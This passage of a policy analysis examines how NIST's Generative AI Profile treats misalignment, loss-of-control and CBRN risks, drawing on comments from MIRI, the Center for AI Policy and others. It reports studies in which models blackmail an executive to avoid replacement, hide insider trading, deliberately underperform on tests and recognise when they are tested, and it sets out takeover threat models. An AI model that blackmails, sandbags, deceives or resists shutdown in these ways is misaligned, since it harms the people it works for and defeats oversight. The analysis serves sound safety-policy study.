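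Under NIST's own definition, risk depends on severity as well as likelihood, so a small or uncertain chance of a catastrophe can be a bigger risk than a common but minor fault. The rule's main weakness is that a company that plans only for the listed risks in effect treats the chance of an unlisted catastrophe as zero.

The rule also depends on regular updates. NIST promised to add risks as "empirical evidence indicates," but it has not updated the risk list since July 2024.

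Some suggested actions are broader than the rule. GV-1.3-006 suggests that organisations reconsider how much risk they tolerate where "large-scale risks could occur", and MS-3.2-001 suggests setting up a process to identify emerging risks. An organisation that follows this advice may well look for dangers outside the twelve categories, but the profile does not describe what they might be.

### Requests to cover loss of control

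The most detailed request for a change came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) asked NIST to add misalignment as a category on the risk list, and defined it as the risks that arise when an AI system's objectives, actions or behaviour "do not align with human values, intentions, or expectations".

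MIRI argued for a separate category because misalignment needs its own tests and precautions and can arise without any particular interaction between a person and the system. A model may learn to pursue something that only coincided with success during training, and keep pursuing it where it causes harm. MIRI also expected that many goals would give a capable system reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any task. It added that developers barely understand how their models work internally, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that plan further ahead and act with less supervision.

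MIRI conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. This helps NIST's case because it places the worst outcomes in the future. But MIRI also gave an existing example of misalignment, sycophancy, which is the tendency of language models to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

The Center for AI Policy, which mainly called for binding law, wanted the profile's list of risks to include "takeover risk", the chance that AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue their own goals at people's expense. It argued that writing a strategic plan is not fundamentally different from writing an essay, so a model that can write essays can learn to write strategic plans. It predicted that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) would be as common as chatbots within a few years. Because agents can copy themselves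 in minutes and run on a few cents' worth of electricity, it argued, they would have an advantage over people even if they were no more intelligent.

The Center for AI Policy's argument is stronger on agents than on takeover. A system that can plan and act may do damage, but it could escape permanently only if it also had a goal that conflicted with its operators' goals and they failed to stop it. The Center did not argue for either condition in detail. The final Profile mentions such agents only as "autonomous agents", in a long list of security threats under MS-2.7-001.

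Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had also raised the subject before the draft came out, naming loss of control alongside accidents and misuse in comments to NIST. It later commented on the draft, as did the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to NIST's list. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights spam and malware, complained that the draft gave relatively little attention to national security. The final Profile does suggest involving national security professionals when a system may raise such risks (GV-2.1-004).

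### What NIST did with MIRI's proposals

According to MIRI, the draft Profile's "Human-AI Configuration" category included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals". MIRI proposed moving everything to do with a system's own goals into a new category. The existing one would still cover people's aversion to algorithms, over-reliance on them, emotional entanglement with AI and tendency to treat it as human.

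The final definition of Human-AI Configuration contains the items that MIRI wanted to keep there and no longer mentions misaligned goals. But NIST did not create the second category. As a result, the final risk list covers misalignment less clearly than the draft did and is further from MIRI's main aim.

The word "misalignment" remains only once in the final text, in an appendix, where NIST writes that acceptable use policies can reduce "misalignment between systems and users". The suggested action that comes closest to addressing misalignment is MS-4.2-003, which is to "verify alignment with intended purpose" using methods that explain a model's decisions. NIST links this action to information integrity and harmful bias. Another action, GV-1.3-003, is to test whether "the model may misuse" CBRN information or hacking abilities. Taken literally, that describes a misaligned model, although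 NIST more likely meant misuse by humans.

MIRI had more success with individual actions. At least five of its proposals have close counterparts in the final Profile.

| MIRI's proposal | Final Profile | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Have protocols to deactivate a system when necessary, even against strong incentives | GV-1.7-001 | No mention of incentives |
| Set up warnings for use in a new domain, for example when a system gains new information or capabilities | MP-4.1-008 | The example is gone |
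| Review safeguards regularly, including the original reasons for calling the system safe | MS-2.5-006 | Almost nothing |
| Check regularly that security and safety measures still work | MS-2.7-009 | Only security measures remain |
| Evaluate the system's ability to get around safeguards | MS-2.6-007 | Evaluate the system's "vulnerabilities" to circumvention |

The wording is so similar that NIST probably used MIRI's letter or another comment with the same text. GV-1.7-001 begins "Protocols are put in place", which is odd because most suggested actions begin with an instruction such as "Establish" or "Review". In MIRI's letter, the same words follow "We recommend that", where they make sense.

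The last change in the table matters most. MIRI wanted developers to test whether an AI system could defeat its own safeguards. The final action covers weaknesses that somebody could exploit, the usual concern of computer security. A developer could carry it out in full by hiring people to attack the model, without examining what the model might do by itself.

NIST also left out several proposals that depend on treating the AI system as a possible adversary. MIRI wanted developers to check whether a model can evade or manipulate its tests, and to run red-teaming exercises as if the model were working against its safeguards. It wanted a positive argument for safety before anyone continued to develop a system capable of large-scale harm. It also asked organisations not to assume that a risk is small because it is hard to measure. MS-1.1-009 suggests that organisations record the risks they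 cannot measure and explain why, but it does not ask them to decide whether it is safe to proceed without the measurement.

### The CBRN entry and its evidence

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which researches pandemics and biological weapons, approved of NIST including chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) risks but objected to the name and content of the draft entry. NIST had called it "CBRN Information" and defined it as easier access to harmful information about CBRN weapons or "other dangerous biological materials".

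The centre considered this entry too broad because it could include general facts about anthrax, which is a natural disease as well as a weapon. "Dangerous biological materials" could even mean a laboratory chemical that causes a severe allergic reaction in one person. The centre also considered the entry too narrow because it covered only information, while an AI system could also coach a novice through practical laboratory work or direct robots that make a pathogen from scratch. It suggested "CBRN Capabilities" instead, limited to harm on the scale of a whole society.

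NIST accepted part of this. The final title is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and the definition now includes the ability to design weapons. These changes address some of what the centre found too narrow. But NIST kept "information", did not limit the entry to large-scale harm, and broadened the last phrase to "other dangerous materials or agents".

The centre also wanted NIST to separate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because AI tools for biological design were advancing quickly while those for nuclear and radiological design were not. It thought companies with limited resources should begin with two dangers: AI that makes it much easier to recreate extinct or laboratory-only viruses, and AI that helps create new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic. NIST kept all four hazards together and did not rank them, so the Profile gives companies no indication that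 a model trained on virus genomes may deserve more attention than one that can explain how a reactor works.

The centre objected that the suggested actions focused on training data. It cited four, all about keeping CBRN information out of the data or checking how much was there. Removing such material may help, but it does nothing about a model that already exists or that acquires new tools after release. The final Profile largely meets this objection. It links 31 suggested actions to CBRN risks, and only three mainly concern training data. Others cover testing before and after deployment (GV-1.2-002), the handling of dangerous requests (MS-2.6-006) and monitoring once a system is in use (MG-4.1-002).

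It is less clear that the entry satisfies NIST's own evidence rule. Its full description begins "In the future", and NIST reports that studies found language models gave "minimal assistance" with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered. NIST also says that existing tools lack some of the capabilities described.

The entry fits the rule if "evidence" means research on whether a danger exists, including research that mostly finds it does not. NIST could also point to work on specialised tools, such as a 2022 paper in its reference list in which Urbina and colleagues showed that a drug-discovery model could generate designs for highly toxic molecules. But it would then be reasonable to include misalignment too. The list also contains a survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues, and a 2023 report by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in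 a simulation, used inside information and hid this from its manager. NIST does not link to either work in its discussion of risks.

If the rule instead requires evidence that AI has already increased the danger, it would exclude misalignment, but also most of the CBRN entry. NIST may have had other reasons to include CBRN. The executive order behind the Profile named these weapons, and few dispute how much harm they can do.

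The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also read the studies of biological risk differently. In an OpenAI experiment, experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning a biological attack, although the differences were not statistically significant. The centre took this as a sign that later models might give real help. It noted that the studies were small and that none had measured the benefit of training a model specifically on material such as virology papers, or of combining a language model with a biological design tool. These are good reasons not to treat the results as proof of safety, but they do not show that 2024 models were dangerous.

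### The separate guidance on misuse

NIST also addressed severe risks in a separate draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), known as NIST AI 800-1. It is for developers of the most capable general models, who can do more to reduce the risk of biological weapons or hacking than a bank or hospital can. If NIST meant the two documents to work together, the Profile had less need to discuss extreme misuse in depth.

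This answers some of the Johns Hopkins centre's concerns well but MIRI's poorly. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, whereas a misaligned system could cause harm even if everyone using it meant well. MIRI (2024) also commented on AI 800-1 that September, but even a thorough document about misuse leaves out misalignment.

A footnote in the final Profile quotes the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops after the technical criteria, such as the number of parameters. The second draft of AI 800-1 quotes more of the definition, including the dangers that make such a model a concern, one of which is "permitting the evasion of human control". The executive order had therefore named a form of loss of control nine months before the final Profile came out.

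The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) also found a gap in the coverage of biological AI models, because not every model built on biological data meets the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. A small, specialised tool could therefore fall outside AI 800-1, and the Profile mentions such tools only briefly. GovAI asked for advice on monitoring AI agents after release and for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

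NIST issued the second draft of its guide to misuse risks in January 2025. EBRC's *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document*, from a consortium of engineering biologists, supported the draft but still called for a better account of the risks from chemical and biological design tools. A March 2026 update to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) described the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, so the guide, which was supposed to cover the worst kinds of misuse, has less standing than the Profile.

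Researchers at UC Berkeley maintain their own profile for general-purpose AI, which shows that misalignment can fit into NIST's framework. After the final Profile came out, they added actions from it to theirs and expanded their coverage of three subjects that NIST's risk list lacks:

- manipulation and deception by AI systems
- "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it could on a test for dangerous abilities
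- situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested

The Berkeley profile places its material on catastrophic risk under existing AI RMF subcategories, mainly Map 5.1, which covers the likelihood and size of a system's effects. It is written mainly for developers of general-purpose models, so it can go into detail that would be useless to a hospital. NIST wrote one text for every sector, which made such detail harder to include, but it could have included a short entry and directed developers elsewhere for the rest.

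### Evidence since the final Profile

NIST's summary of the evidence on biological risk soon became out of date. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic said it had introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

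Anthropic's new safeguards included filters to block help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. These decisions show what developers fear, but they do not measure how much more likely an attack has become. Still, they support the Johns Hopkins centre's warning that the studies' reassuring findings might not hold for later models. A company that relied on the Profile's description today would underestimate how seriously leading developers take the risk.

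Evidence on misalignment has changed even more. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read confidential messages and send emails. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials. Models from every developer did something similarly harmful in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals.

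These experiments fall well short of the takeover that the Center for AI Policy described. Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, and it had seen no such behaviour in real use. But the results weaken the argument that misaligned behaviour is only a speculative risk of future systems. The blackmail scenario also resembles an example that NIST dropped from MP-4.1-008, in which a system gains access to new information that invalidates earlier assumptions about safety.

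OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports joint work with Apollo Research that is relevant to MIRI's proposals about testing. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model read that its developers might not release it if it did too well on chemistry questions, and deliberately got some wrong. Training against covert behaviour made such behaviour much rarer across a range of tests. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

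Because the tests were artificial, they are weak evidence that models in ordinary use would do serious harm, but much better evidence that a test score can understate what a model can do. Many of the Profile's suggested actions under Measure rely on such scores, and none includes checking whether the model is deliberately underperforming.
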